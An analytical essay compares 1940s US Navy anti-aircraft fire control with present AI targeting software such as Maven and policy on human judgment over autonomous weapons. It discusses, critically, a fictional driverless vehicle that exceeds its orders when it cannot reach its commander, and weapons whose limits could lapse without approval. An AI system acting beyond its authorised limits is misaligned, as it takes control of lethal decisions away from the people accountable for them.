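The Mark 51 director had the Mark 14 sight mounted on a hand-turned stand some distance from the gun, away from the worst smoke and vibration. A man turned the stand to follow the aircraft, and power drives turned a mount of two or four 40 mm guns to match his movements, including the lead. A range setter stood beside him. The navy bought more than 13,000 of these directors and about 90,000 of the sights.

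Both approaches used motors on the guns and kept a man watching the target. They differed in how much information the machine needed before it could produce an answer, and in how many people had to cooperate to supply that information.

| Task | Mark 37 with 5-inch guns | Mark 14 on a 20 mm gun | Mark 51 with 40 mm guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and identify the aircraft | Control officer | Gunner and range setter, within their orders | Sector officer or director pointer |
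| Follow it | Pointer and trainer, helped by motors | Gunner | Director pointer |
| Find the range | Radar or rangefinder operator | Range setter, by eye | Range setter, usually by eye |
| Work out its motion | Computer, from the crew's corrections | Gyroscopes, turning rate only | Gyroscopes, turning rate only |
| Set the fuze | Motor, on the computer's order | None needed, since shells burst on contact | None needed, since shells burst on contact |
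| Move the gun | Motor | Gunner | Motor |
| Fire | Director crew | Gunner | Director pointer |

The Mark 37 crew no longer did the estimating, the arithmetic or the physical work of aiming the guns. They still chose the target, tracked it and made the decision to fire, and gun crews still loaded by hand.

### What the wartime figures show

Popular accounts of the sight can be unreliable. Draper's *U.S. Navy Mark 14 Gunsight, MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, 1940s*, from the laboratory that helped Sperry to develop the sight, says that the battleship *South Dakota* used it to shoot down several kamikaze aircraft in a battle in 1942. Japan began its organised suicide attacks in October 1944, although some pilots of damaged aircraft had crashed into ships before then. The page also gives no count of rounds or hits for the battle, so it is weak evidence of how well the sight worked.

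The United States Fleet's *Antiaircraft Action Summary* of October 1945, the last in the series, is a better source. It lists how many rounds ships fired and how many aircraft they shot down, which gives the average number of rounds per aircraft shot down.

| Period | 5-inch, ordinary fuze | 5-inch, proximity fuze | 40 mm | 20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 252 | Not yet in use | 2,788 | 1,809 |
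| 1943 | 592 | 150 | 1,418 | 6,017 |
| 1944 | 1,157 | 421 | 2,364 | 9,348 |
| 1945, to August | 627 | 366 | 1,508 | 4,398 |
| Whole war | 654 | 340 | 1,713 | 5,287 |

The 40 mm figure for 1942 is based on only two aircraft. The kill counts are also less certain than the counts of rounds fired, because several guns usually fired at the same aircraft and assessors had to divide the credit, sometimes into halves.

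The proximity fuze contained a small radio transmitter and burst the shell when the signal reflected from an aircraft was strong enough. The best wartime versions worked at up to 100 feet. The fuze removed one of the hardest parts of the calculation, predicting when the shell should burst. The 5-inch guns fired both proximity and ordinary shells under the same directors, so the fuze's effect can be separated from the control system's. Over the whole war, it took 1.9 times as many ordinary shells as proximity shells to shoot down an aircraft. The October summary also cites an analysis that put the advantage at about three to one.

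Even the lower figure may slightly overstate the fuze's effect. Air Force, Pacific Fleet recommended proximity fuzes for half to three quarters of the shells fired against torpedo attacks in twilight or moonlight, but for only 15 per cent in full darkness. Ships that followed this advice therefore fired more of their ordinary shells when the shooting was hardest. Still, a twofold gain from changing the shell alone is large, and the fuze probably deserves some of the credit that people give to the computer.

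The table is much worse evidence about the sights and directors, because other conditions changed too. The Mark 14 reached the fleet in 1942, and over the next two years the 20 mm guns went from 1,809 rounds for each aircraft shot down to 9,348. United States Fleet attributes the general increase to more guns and ships firing at each target, more night attacks, faster aircraft, orders to open fire at extreme range, and too little training. The figures improved in 1945, partly because gunners had more experience and partly because many of the Japanese aircraft were old and their pilots unskilled.

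In the most direct test of the Mark 14, gunners using it at a training centre over six months scored about one and a half times as many hits as those aiming by tracer. The April summary, which reports this test, also mentions that some ships had criticised the sight in action. The October summary credits guns under the Mark 51 with more aircraft than any other combination of gun and control. But this total does not show that the Mark 51 was more accurate, because the navy had far more of these directors than of any larger system, and the 40 mm was a very good gun.

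The best evidence for comparing the two answers comes from 5-inch guns, because either a Mark 37 or a small director such as the Mark 51 could control them. The April summary estimates that a suicide aircraft under fire inside 4,000 yards was less than a third as likely to survive when the small director controlled the guns as when the Mark 37 did. Yet it puts the Mark 51's average error at 15 to 20 mils, almost the same as the Mark 37's at those ranges.

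That makes the claim hard to accept in full. According to the summary, an aircraft had a 70 per cent chance of surviving against the Mark 37 if three twin 5-inch mounts began firing at 4,000 yards. Cutting that chance to a third of that figure would take about four times as many effective bursts, which a director with a similar aiming error could not produce. The small director was certainly quicker to point at a new target, so the guns could start firing sooner, which may explain some of the difference.

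By August 1945 the navy was less sure that small directors should control the 5-inch guns at all. United States Fleet reported considerable disagreement, and the main complaint against the small directors was smoke and blast. In early trials by an experimental force in the Atlantic, a well-trained crew with a well-adjusted Mark 37 director also hit quickly. The report suggested that the choice might depend on which director's crew and equipment were in better condition.

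There was no such dispute at long range. The April summary gave an aircraft a 47 per cent chance of surviving the same three mounts if they opened fire at 10,000 yards, and a 70 per cent chance if they did so at 4,000. The automatic system was valuable if the crew had time to use it; otherwise, the small director was a sensible choice.

### Who could open fire on a suicide aircraft

Suicide attacks left gunners less time. Anti-aircraft fire had previously driven off many attackers without shooting them down, but a pilot who intended to die was much harder to deter. Between October 1944 and January 1945 the navy counted 312 attempts to crash into ships, of which 121 succeeded. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, suicide attacks in the Philippines campaign struck or damaged 130 American and Allied ships, sank 20 and killed at least 1,400 sailors.

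The 5-inch guns did badly against suicide aircraft. They accounted for 18 per cent of those shot down by ships, compared with 39 per cent of the aircraft ships shot down in the first half of 1944. Ships in the Philippines opened fire at an average of 4,400 yards, about 40 seconds before an aircraft flying at 200 knots would reach them. Attacking pilots hid in cloud or came out of the sun. They also followed American aircraft home, and radar operators often lost them among the friendly contacts.

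The rules about who could open fire had already begun to change. In April 1944, six months before the raids, Air Force, Pacific Fleet made the captain responsible for opening fire but told him to delegate the decision when time was critical. If fast aircraft suddenly came at the ship out of cloud or the sun, the gunnery control officer and others could fire without waiting to identify them. The instructions state, in capitals, that "the enemy character is assumed by its action" then. When there was ample warning, or when friendly fighters were nearby, the decision stayed with the captain.

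The cruiser *Vincennes* took delegation further. By day, when an attack might be close, her crew left the 5-inch mounts on the centreline under the two Mark 37 directors to deal with distant aircraft. They switched the four side mounts to four Mark 51 directors, one for each quarter of the ship, and put an officer in charge of each sector. When somebody saw an aircraft, often already in its dive, he pointed it out to the man at the director, who called "on target". The sector officer ordered the guns to open fire, and the 20 mm guns joined in when the aircraft came within their range. They all stopped when he ordered them to cease fire.

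Her captain called the arrangement extremely effective. His evidence was two aircraft that had dived on ships in the formation, and one of the aircraft had hit its target. Still, United States Fleet printed his account as a good example and added that the director controlling the guns should also have authority to open fire when necessary. On paper at least, the decision to open fire had moved in about a year from the captain to an officer in charge of one quarter of the ship, and then to the man following the aircraft.

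Some captains resisted giving the small directors control of the 5-inch guns because their most experienced men were in the Mark 37 and its plotting room, the crews at the small directors were newer, and many friendly aircraft and ships were nearby. The April summary acknowledged these reasons but described the loss of efficiency as unacceptable.

Commanders delegated firing to the gunners but set the rules beforehand, including which sector each group of guns should cover and at what range it should open fire. They also set routes for returning American aircraft, so that ships could fire on any aircraft that did not follow them. The fast carrier groups added a coordinator who passed radar information between ships, but one group's plan specified that he was "in no sense a control officer". Each ship remained free to decide when to fire.

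Between February and April 1945, 86 per cent of the suicide aircraft that attacked the fast carrier force missed, compared with 52 per cent from October to January. Better equipment cannot explain much of the increase, since the force already had some of the navy's best. United States Fleet gives part of the credit to sector control and to sharing information between ships. But it also lists earlier firing, more proximity fuzes, more training and a lack of large coordinated attacks, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Every miss also counts as a success for the guns, even if the pilot misjudged his dive.

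The new rules increased the risk to friendly aircraft. By August 1945 the navy was training lookouts and gunners to treat any aircraft making a threatening approach as an enemy until they had definitely identified it as something else. Gunners were also hard to restrain once others had started firing. Air Force, Pacific Fleet had warned that the sound of 40 mm guns tended to make the 20 mm crews fire too early, and that ships needed a reliable way to stop them.

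The sailor at a Mark 51 could usually see the aircraft he was about to fire at, whereas Fergusson at Jutland chose a target from reports he could not check. The sailor had good information for deciding whether to fire, but only a few seconds to use it. The fleet's results tables count enemy aircraft and damaged ships, so they do not show how often gunners fired on their own side.

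## Present views on human control of AI targeting

In 1945 a person still chose which aircraft the guns would fire at, even when a computer and motors did nearly everything afterwards. Armed forces now also use software that helps to find and choose targets. Some people want human judgment applied to every attack, and others want it built into the orders and limits that commanders set beforehand. In defence against missiles and drone swarms, some would leave a person little more than the power to stop the weapon.

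### What Maven does

The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It is a decision support system, meaning software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes it as a mission control platform with a digital map and reports that every US combatant command uses it. The Pentagon plans to give it stable, long-term funding.

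Maven combines data from many sensors on that map, a step known as data fusion. Computer vision software, which recognises objects in images, picks out possible targets. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain*, relying on one unnamed official, describes a newer layer of generative AI. Staff give it a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them, considering factors such as where aircraft are. People then review the ranking and decide what to do. Software can also suggest which weapon to use against which target.

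The US Army divides targeting into four phases: decide, detect, deliver and assess. The Modern War Institute, at the West Point military academy, published a proposal to use AI in all four, to help set priorities, recognise targets, match them with weapons and estimate the damage afterwards. The table compares these functions with the ten tasks of naval gunnery.

| Task | Naval guns in 1945 | Targeting with AI support |
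|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the target | Lookouts and radar operators | Software searches images and other data, alongside analysts |
| 2. Identify it | Officers and gunners | Software proposes a label and an analyst checks it |
| 3. Choose it, and the weapon | Captain, or someone acting for him | Software ranks targets and suggests weapons, and a commander decides |
| 4. Measure its position | Radar or rangefinder operator | Software and analysts, from images and maps |
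| 5. Predict its movement | Computer | Software, though a building needs no prediction |
| 6. Correct for wind and roll | Computer and gyroscopes | The weapon's own guidance |
| 7. Aim | Motors, or a gunner | The weapon's own guidance |
| 8. Fire | Director crew or gunner | Weapon crew, once a commander approves |
| 9. Spot | Spotter | Analysts, with software that estimates damage |
| 10. Correct | Spotter and gunnery officer | Commander decides whether to strike again |

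Naval machines worked mostly in the middle of the chain, but the new software does much of its work in the first three rows, which the early gunnery writers left to the captain without suggesting a method. The Modern War Institute's article expresses hope that the software could eliminate "human-introduced error" when staff vet targets. Arthur Pollen made the same argument about copying figures from one dial to another, which took little judgment. Vetting a target is mostly judgment, so the argument is weaker here. The article says commanders should keep the final decision.

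In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long anyone spent on each. If checking a target took one person half an hour, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours, or about 42 people on twelve-hour shifts. A large headquarters could manage that. If every strike also needed approval from one of two officers on duty, each target would get less than three minutes of an officer's time. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war. That would have given them more time, but the information could then have gone out of date, as press reports suggest it had before a strike on a school in Minab.

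Accounts of the human role differ. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran. A defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always in the loop. But *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, the software company SoftwareSeni's retelling of a Bloomberg report, says that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved new, unpublished targeting doctrine under which a commander monitors strikes that AI initiates and can veto them, sometimes within seconds.

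A second-hand account of an unpublished text is weak evidence. But if it is right, the change is large, because replacing required approval with a veto means that a strike goes ahead, rather than being held, when the officer does nothing.

### A person judges each attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, set out its position on autonomous weapons in 2021. It wants states to ban those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that select human beings as targets. For the rest, it wants limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, so that a person can apply judgment to a specific attack. It also wants someone to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

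The legal argument for this view is that the laws of war require the people who plan or decide on an attack to check that the target is military and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Both judgments depend on circumstances, which can change. A bus depot might hold army lorries on Monday and refugees on Thursday, so an approval that covers every depot in a city for a week cannot account for what is in each one when the weapon arrives.

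*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) rejects meaningful human control as a standard but gives a fair summary of what the standard's supporters ask for. They want operators to have training, clear and reliable information, a way to intervene, and enough time to understand what they are seeing. They also want the system to be predictable and well tested, and someone to be accountable for it from design to retirement.

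These demands also apply to software that only proposes targets. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that their concern went beyond weapons that can select and engage targets themselves.

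A difficulty for this view is deciding what counts as one attack. A captain who gave permission to open fire authorised many salvoes, and nobody thought he should approve each one, because they were all aimed at the same ship. A commander might similarly sign a list of 200 buildings and call it one attack. Supporters could reasonably reply that each target needs its own judgment if its identification could be wrong independently of the others. Under that rule, the commander would have to judge each of the 200 buildings separately, while a single decision would still cover every salvo fired at one ship.

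Hepworth and colleagues object that close control sacrifices the speed that makes these machines worth having and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Jamming is a serious problem for a drone far from its base but matters much less when headquarters staff are approving a target list. Supporters of careful judgment can accept that losing speed is a military disadvantage and still think such judgment worthwhile.

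Governments have not agreed on a standard. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons in September 2025. Britain's rules require "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in its principles. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN group has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

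The group works by consensus, and its mandate was to report in 2026 on the elements of a possible international agreement. The new phrase is easier to agree on because it leaves open whether a person must judge each attack. States that want a person to approve every target can accept it, as can states that consider good testing and clear orders sufficient. States also have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, the subject of the talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

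### Control through command

An operator's approval of a shot comes at the end of a long series of decisions. Much earlier, people decide what a machine may fire at, where and for how long, and whether it has passed hard enough tests. The case for control through command is that people making these earlier decisions can have time and expert advice, while an operator approving one shot after another may have neither.

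The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, calls the 2023 version its first major update.

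The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may also perform other tasks, such as finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking those already selected, and timing the shot. One particular flotilla would count as a specific group, but "any destroyer of this class" is too broad, so a weapon given that instruction would be choosing its own targets.

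The directive does not cover unguided shells, but its definitions can still help classify the older systems. The Mark 37 would be semi-autonomous, because the control officer chose the aircraft before the computer took over. The guns would have become autonomous only if the machinery had also picked the next aircraft. By the same test, a missile that flies to a building a commander has chosen is semi-autonomous, even if software found the building, identified it and ranked it first.

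This leaves a gap around systems such as Maven. The directive covers weapon systems, and software that recommends a target without controlling a weapon may not count as one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software leading to a strike as a weapon system. That seems right for software whose proposals commanders usually accept, since a mistake there can cause the same harm as a mistake in the missile. A related weakness, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, is that some weapons can already run autonomously and only policy keeps them in the semi-autonomous category. A change of orders would move them out of it without any change to the machine.

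The directive requires realistic tests of the weapons it covers, including tests against an enemy who adapts. Operators must have a display they can understand and clear ways to switch functions on and off. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces receive them.

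Critics doubt how firmly the directive binds anyone. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objects that it doesn't clearly define an "appropriate level" of judgment and that officials can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) makes similar complaints, though it welcomes the added design constraints and review requirements. The missing definition is the more serious fault. A flexible standard makes sense for weapons as different as a torpedo and a drone swarm, but commanders and testers still need to know what would fail to meet it.

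In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for AI and autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that systems would have to allow supervision, intervention and a return to manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds from the office that the Senate draft puts in charge of checking that these systems work.

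The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, about the risks of a rapid rewrite, including weaker testing and less room for human judgment. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the best guide to American policy.

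The military is also preparing to use many more of these weapons. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to name a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. The new command needs authority from Congress, although the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The approved mission is about building unmanned weapons quickly and cheaply, and does not mention human judgment. If each operator had more machines, it would be harder to approve every attack, and human control would depend more on orders given in advance.

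Hepworth and colleagues propose giving machines orders in the way that many Western armies give them to subordinates. The commander explains the purpose of a mission and its limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In their fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle and tells it to report back if the journey will take more than 5 per cent longer than planned. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards.

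For an ambulance, that is probably the right decision. A weapon that exceeded its limits because nobody answered would violate Directive 3000.09. The example therefore leaves out the hardest case for command, which is what an armed machine should do when it reaches the limit of its orders and cannot request new ones. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that people may not always be able to predict an AI system's behavior. If so, the limits have to be strict enough to hold when predictions are wrong.

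The standing rules for when gunners in American carrier groups could open fire in 1945 are a good naval precedent. They allowed fast decisions and limited some of the mistakes. But a gunner could recognise an American aircraft that had strayed from its assigned route and hold his fire for a reason nobody had written down. A machine can make such an exception only if its designers foresaw the case or its training happened to prepare it.

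### When defence leaves no time

Even a well-informed operator may be too slow against missiles and swarms of drones. Suppose a ship detects eight missiles 25 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in about 83 seconds. If one person takes ten seconds to examine and approve each shot, the last approval comes about three seconds before impact. A second operator would halve the total approval time, but an attack with sixteen missiles would bring it back to 80 seconds.

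The US Navy accepted this reasoning long ago. Its Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can search for, track and fire at a missile without an order for each shot. Directive 3000.09 exempts such weapons from senior review if they defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses more weapons than the defence can handle one by one. To be exempt, the weapon must also target objects, not people, and have an operator supervising it. Exempt weapons must still pass their tests and allow appropriate human judgment.

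People who want a person to judge each attack can accept much of the automation in a warship's missile defence. A missile flying at a warship is almost certainly a military target, and the defence lasts a minute or two in a small area, often with few civilians nearby. These conditions come close to meeting the limits the Red Cross proposes. The commander exercises judgment when switching the weapon on, by considering what else might be flying nearby.

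The argument depends on the attacker setting the pace. A suicide aircraft 40 seconds from a ship did so, but a force that plans its own strikes can usually decide how many to launch in a day. A mobile missile launcher that fires and drives off falls in between, because a slow decision may let it fire again. There is no such reason to hurry a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow. CNN quotes Gary Corn, a former senior military lawyer, who describes the choice as "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors". A commander has more choice in a planned campaign than in defence against a swarm, when there may be no alternative.

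The directive's exemptions also go further than this argument justifies. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even if the attack is neither fast nor overwhelming. Losing an uncrewed boat is expensive and may end a mission, but no one is aboard to be killed. Waiting for a person to approve the shot would often be an acceptable risk, especially if the approaching object might be a fishing boat.

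A supervisor's power to stop the weapon can also be of very little use. Under the directive, he should be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. With 83 seconds for the whole attack, he has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act before the next interceptor launches. He can probably stop a gun that keeps firing after the raid is over, but he is much less likely to save a friendly aircraft that the system has just mistaken for a missile.

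### How far the comparison with naval guns holds

A rangekeeper predicted where a chosen ship would be when the shells landed, and a spotter could report its error in yards. When software wrongly labels a school as a barracks, correcting the aim will not help. More accurate weapons make this kind of mistake worse, since a guided bomb sent to the wrong building will probably hit it.

The error may also stay hidden. At sea, a splash showed within a minute or so that the range was wrong. After an air strike, images can show that the building has collapsed, which confirms that the weapon worked but not that the building was a barracks. Finding that out may require witnesses, intercepted messages or a site visit, and the answer may come months later or never.

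Checking a sample of targets is not a reliable substitute for checking every one. Suppose 20 targets in a list of 1,000 are wrong, and investigators examine 50 chosen at random. On average they will find one mistake, but about 35 per cent of the time they will find none. A headquarters could then conclude in good faith that its list had no errors.

Another difference is that the new software learns from examples. Ford's engineers knew the equations in the rangekeeper because they had built each one out of gears. When its predictions went wrong, the operator could check a short list of possible causes. A program that has learned to recognise missile launchers from thousands of images has no equation for a launcher. It may rely on shadows, or on the kind of road where launchers were usually parked, and nobody may notice until the program is used in a different landscape.

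The Modern War Institute's article treats this as both a legal and a technical problem. It discusses a study in the *Naval Engineers Journal* that rejected random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, because their choice of target could not be explained. The article calls this a "legal showstopper", since commanders must be able to justify an attack. It also warns that neural networks need more labelled data than tactical units often have. Yet modern computer vision generally relies on neural networks, which are at least as hard to interpret as random forests. If armies applied the article's standard strictly, they would have to give up much of the software they already use to find targets. A more practical standard would let armies use software they cannot explain to find places to look, but require them to justify any attack with evidence that a person can examine.

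Targeting software also changes far more often than rangekeepers did. Most American battleships kept the Mark I rangekeeper for over twenty years, so an officer could spend a career learning how it behaved. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends copying the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop tools together. This should help the engineers fix what annoys or misleads operators. But a program may behave differently after an update, which makes earlier experience with it less useful. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when a weapon's software changes, but a recommendation system that the directive doesn't cover might not get it.

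A defender of the comparison can reply that identifying and choosing targets was hard at sea too. James Fergusson had to rely on reports from aloft at Jutland, and radar operators in 1945 lost track of attackers among friendly aircraft. Spotting did not correct such mistakes, so when naval crews misidentified a target, their feedback was often as poor as a modern targeting staff's.

The reply is right about the difficulty, but the naval machines are not a precedent for software that identifies targets, because none of the rangekeepers, directors or gunsights did that. Their trials show how well the machines calculated and how well people ran them, but provide almost no evidence of how often a machine would mistake one kind of object for another. The naval cases in which people misidentified targets are useful more narrowly, as evidence of what happens when someone with authority to fire depends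 on information he cannot check.

So naval history does not justify assuming that errors will soon become apparent, or that automating the work before a decision leaves the decision unchanged. Fergusson's position is closer to that of a commander looking at Maven's map. Both had the authority to refuse a target but did not always have a reason to, because most of what they knew about it came from the people or machines that proposed it.

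The naval lesson about testing applies almost unchanged to automated targeting. Testing a program only on clear images of known vehicles is like having gun crews practice on a steadily towed sleeve. The program needs trials with decoys, bad weather, old maps and civilian objects that resemble military ones, and with crews who do not know which targets are false.

The Mark 8 rangekeeper could turn the director and so produce the bearing that was meant to test the rangekeeper. An automated targeting system can create the same false agreement. Suppose one program finds a building, another summarizes the first program's output, and an analyst compares the summary with a map marked by the first program. The finding, summary and map agree, but all three depend on the first program's reading of the building. The navy's remedy was the trainer's on-target signal. A modern equivalent would require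 the analyst to confirm the target from a source the software had not used, such as the original image or a recent report from someone on the ground, and to be able to read that source without the software's help.

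## Do people keep the skill to check the machine?

An analyst whose software has done most of the image reading for several years may no longer be good at reading images himself. Navies ran a similar risk each time a machine took over part of gunnery. Crews could safely forget the skills that nobody needed again, but they also lost practice at others that they would need as soon as a machine failed. Running and repairing the machines also took skills that no gunner had needed before.

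### What became of each gunnery skill

Working out gun orders on paper was the easiest skill to give up. According to the textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, officers still used the method to analyse a shoot afterwards, but it had always been too slow to be much use in action.

American crews still needed to time their shots to the ship's roll after continuous aim became standard, even though that skill then looked just as dispensable. According to a NavWeaps study of the US Navy's confidential reports on gunnery exercises from 1920 to 1945, battleships usually kept their guns at a fixed elevation, and the man at the director fired as the roll brought his sight into line. Gyroscopes gradually took over this job between the wars. The navy would have had to start teaching the skill again if it had stopped in 1905.

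Judging shell splashes by eye took keen sight, good judgment and long training. In 1945, officers testing a new radar in the battleship *Iowa* reported that even the most inexperienced officer, after a brief explanation, could use it to locate a splash to within 100 yards. Ships then had much less reason to train visual spotters, although they would need visual spotters if the radar failed. A good visual spotter was also often better than radar at judging deflection.

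| Skill | What took it over | Did crews still need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing gun orders on paper | Plotting, then the rangekeeper | Only to analyse a shoot afterwards |
| Timing a shot to the roll | Continuous aim, then gyroscopes | Yes, at older directors |
| Aiming a turret through its own sights | Director | Yes, if the director or its cables failed |
| Averaging ranges by eye on a plot | Rangekeeper, then radar | Yes, to check the rangekeeper or replace it |
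| Judging splashes by eye | Radar | Yes, if the radar failed, and often for deflection |
| Tuning a rangekeeper | Nothing, because the skill was new | Yes, whenever the ship used one |
| Maintaining motors, gyroscopes and circuits | Nothing, because much of the skill was new | Yes, all the time |

The new skills were demanding. According to NavWeaps, tuning a rangekeeper took practice and a good knowledge of vector mathematics. The number of guns a ship had in action could also depend on maintenance. During the battleship *Nevada*'s long-range practice in 1924–25, the shock of the first salvo threw open a switch and disabled one turret's training (rotating) gear for the rest of the shoot. The elevating gear later failed in two other turrets.

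### Keeping crews in practice

The US Navy's main method was to make ships compete. Every battleship fired at least once a year, a formula turned the results into a merit score, and the winners received trophies and prize money. Scientific American's *Target Practice* describes pointers, sight setters and loaders training daily against one another. Ships could develop their own procedures, and Weapons and Warfare credits this freedom with producing devices such as the range clock. Boards of officers then compared the results and spread the best methods through the fleet. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more generally that designers treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would succeed without it.

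Hone (2017), in *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works*, argues that the Guadalcanal campaign of late 1942 proved the value of the navy's habit of constantly reassessing its tactics. The campaign is good evidence that officers could learn new methods quickly, but weaker evidence that crews kept old skills they rarely used.

The scoring also encouraged ships to exploit the rules. Ships were not allowed to measure the range to the target before opening fire, so one battleship measured the range to the tug towing it. To compare ships fairly, the navy gave them nearly identical conditions, usually a target moving at less than ten knots on an almost parallel course in good visibility. This kept the range rate low, so operators got little practice at spotting a bad estimate and correcting it quickly.

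Running hand plots beside the rangekeeper, as the board in the *Texas* had recommended, was an easy way to keep the plotters in practice. They did the same work in every shoot, whether or not anyone used their answer. Weapons and Warfare notes that the plots could also replace the machine if it failed.

Crews could practise other skills only when equipment failed, so umpires sometimes imposed failures. In an exercise in 1930–31, an officer cut off the *New York*'s reports from spotting aircraft after the second salvo and its fire control telephones after the fifth. One turret then began aiming independently, "for some unaccountable reason" in the gunnery officer's words, which probably caused the wild shots in the last two salvos. NavWeaps replotted the fall of shot against the outline of a real battleship and counted two hits in each of the third, fourth and fifth salvos, one in the sixth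 and none in the seventh.

If each shell had kept the same independent chance of hitting, the last two salvos would have done this badly by luck about one time in fourteen. The true chance of so poor a result was probably higher, because shells in one salvo share errors. The admiral's report said the crew handled the failures correctly and promptly, apart from some difficulty with the voice tubes. The drill was useful mainly because it showed that one turret crew did not know what to do when the telephones went dead.

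Evidence from battle is even thinner. A ship that fell back on local control had usually taken serious damage, so casualties, smoke and broken equipment would have worsened its shooting even if every gunlayer had been fully practised. No set of battle reports separates these effects from the effect of lost skill.

Crews also lost skill for reasons unrelated to automation. Two officers of the battleship *New Mexico* complained in the 1930s that gunnery officers moved on much too often, so that "we continue to start at zero each first of July". The brighter sailors left the guns to become bakers, storekeepers or mechanics, because those trades would earn them a living after the navy. A targeting staff that replaces its analysts every couple of years would have the same problem whether or not it used software.

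### Bainbridge's argument

A crew whose equipment often breaks down gets plenty of practice at coping. In a long firing test in 1942, the *Idaho* had 205 faults in 597 rounds, about one for every three. The newer *Massachusetts* had 14 in 786 rounds in action the same year, or one for every 56. These were mostly faults in the guns and their loading gear, but a more reliable computer likewise gives its operator less practice at working without it.

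The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge extended this observation to automation in general in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. She starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves people the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. By then the operator is out of practice. Physical skills decay without use, especially the sense of how hard and how soon to act, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and set the process swinging back and forth. The process is also probably already behaving abnormally, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

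Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall most easily what they use often. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a current picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge reports that some plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. An operator who has to take over in seconds doesn't have time to do this.

She recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or providing a simulator if that was impossible. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get any practice.

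Bainbridge's paper is short and gives no figures for how fast skill declines. Its argument fits a turret crew under director fire very well, but it fits the man at a Ford rangekeeper less well, because he compared predictions with observations and corrected the settings in every shoot. The captain of the *Louisiana* had considered it a drawback that the Ford needed an officer, but this work kept the officer in practice. An analyst who approves or rejects a finished list from software has much less to do, so his position is closer to the turret crew's.

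Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and she suspected that the plants were "riding on their skills", which their successors would never have learned.

### Air defence crews who became supervisors

The US Army met this problem with Patriot, a missile system that can choose and engage targets automatically while its crew watches. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, describe how air defence crews had gone from operating a weapon to supervising a process. They expected the main problems to be skill decay and losing track of the situation. They also warned that automation often increases the need for training, because crews must be competent in both automatic and manual operation but get little experience of manual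 operation.

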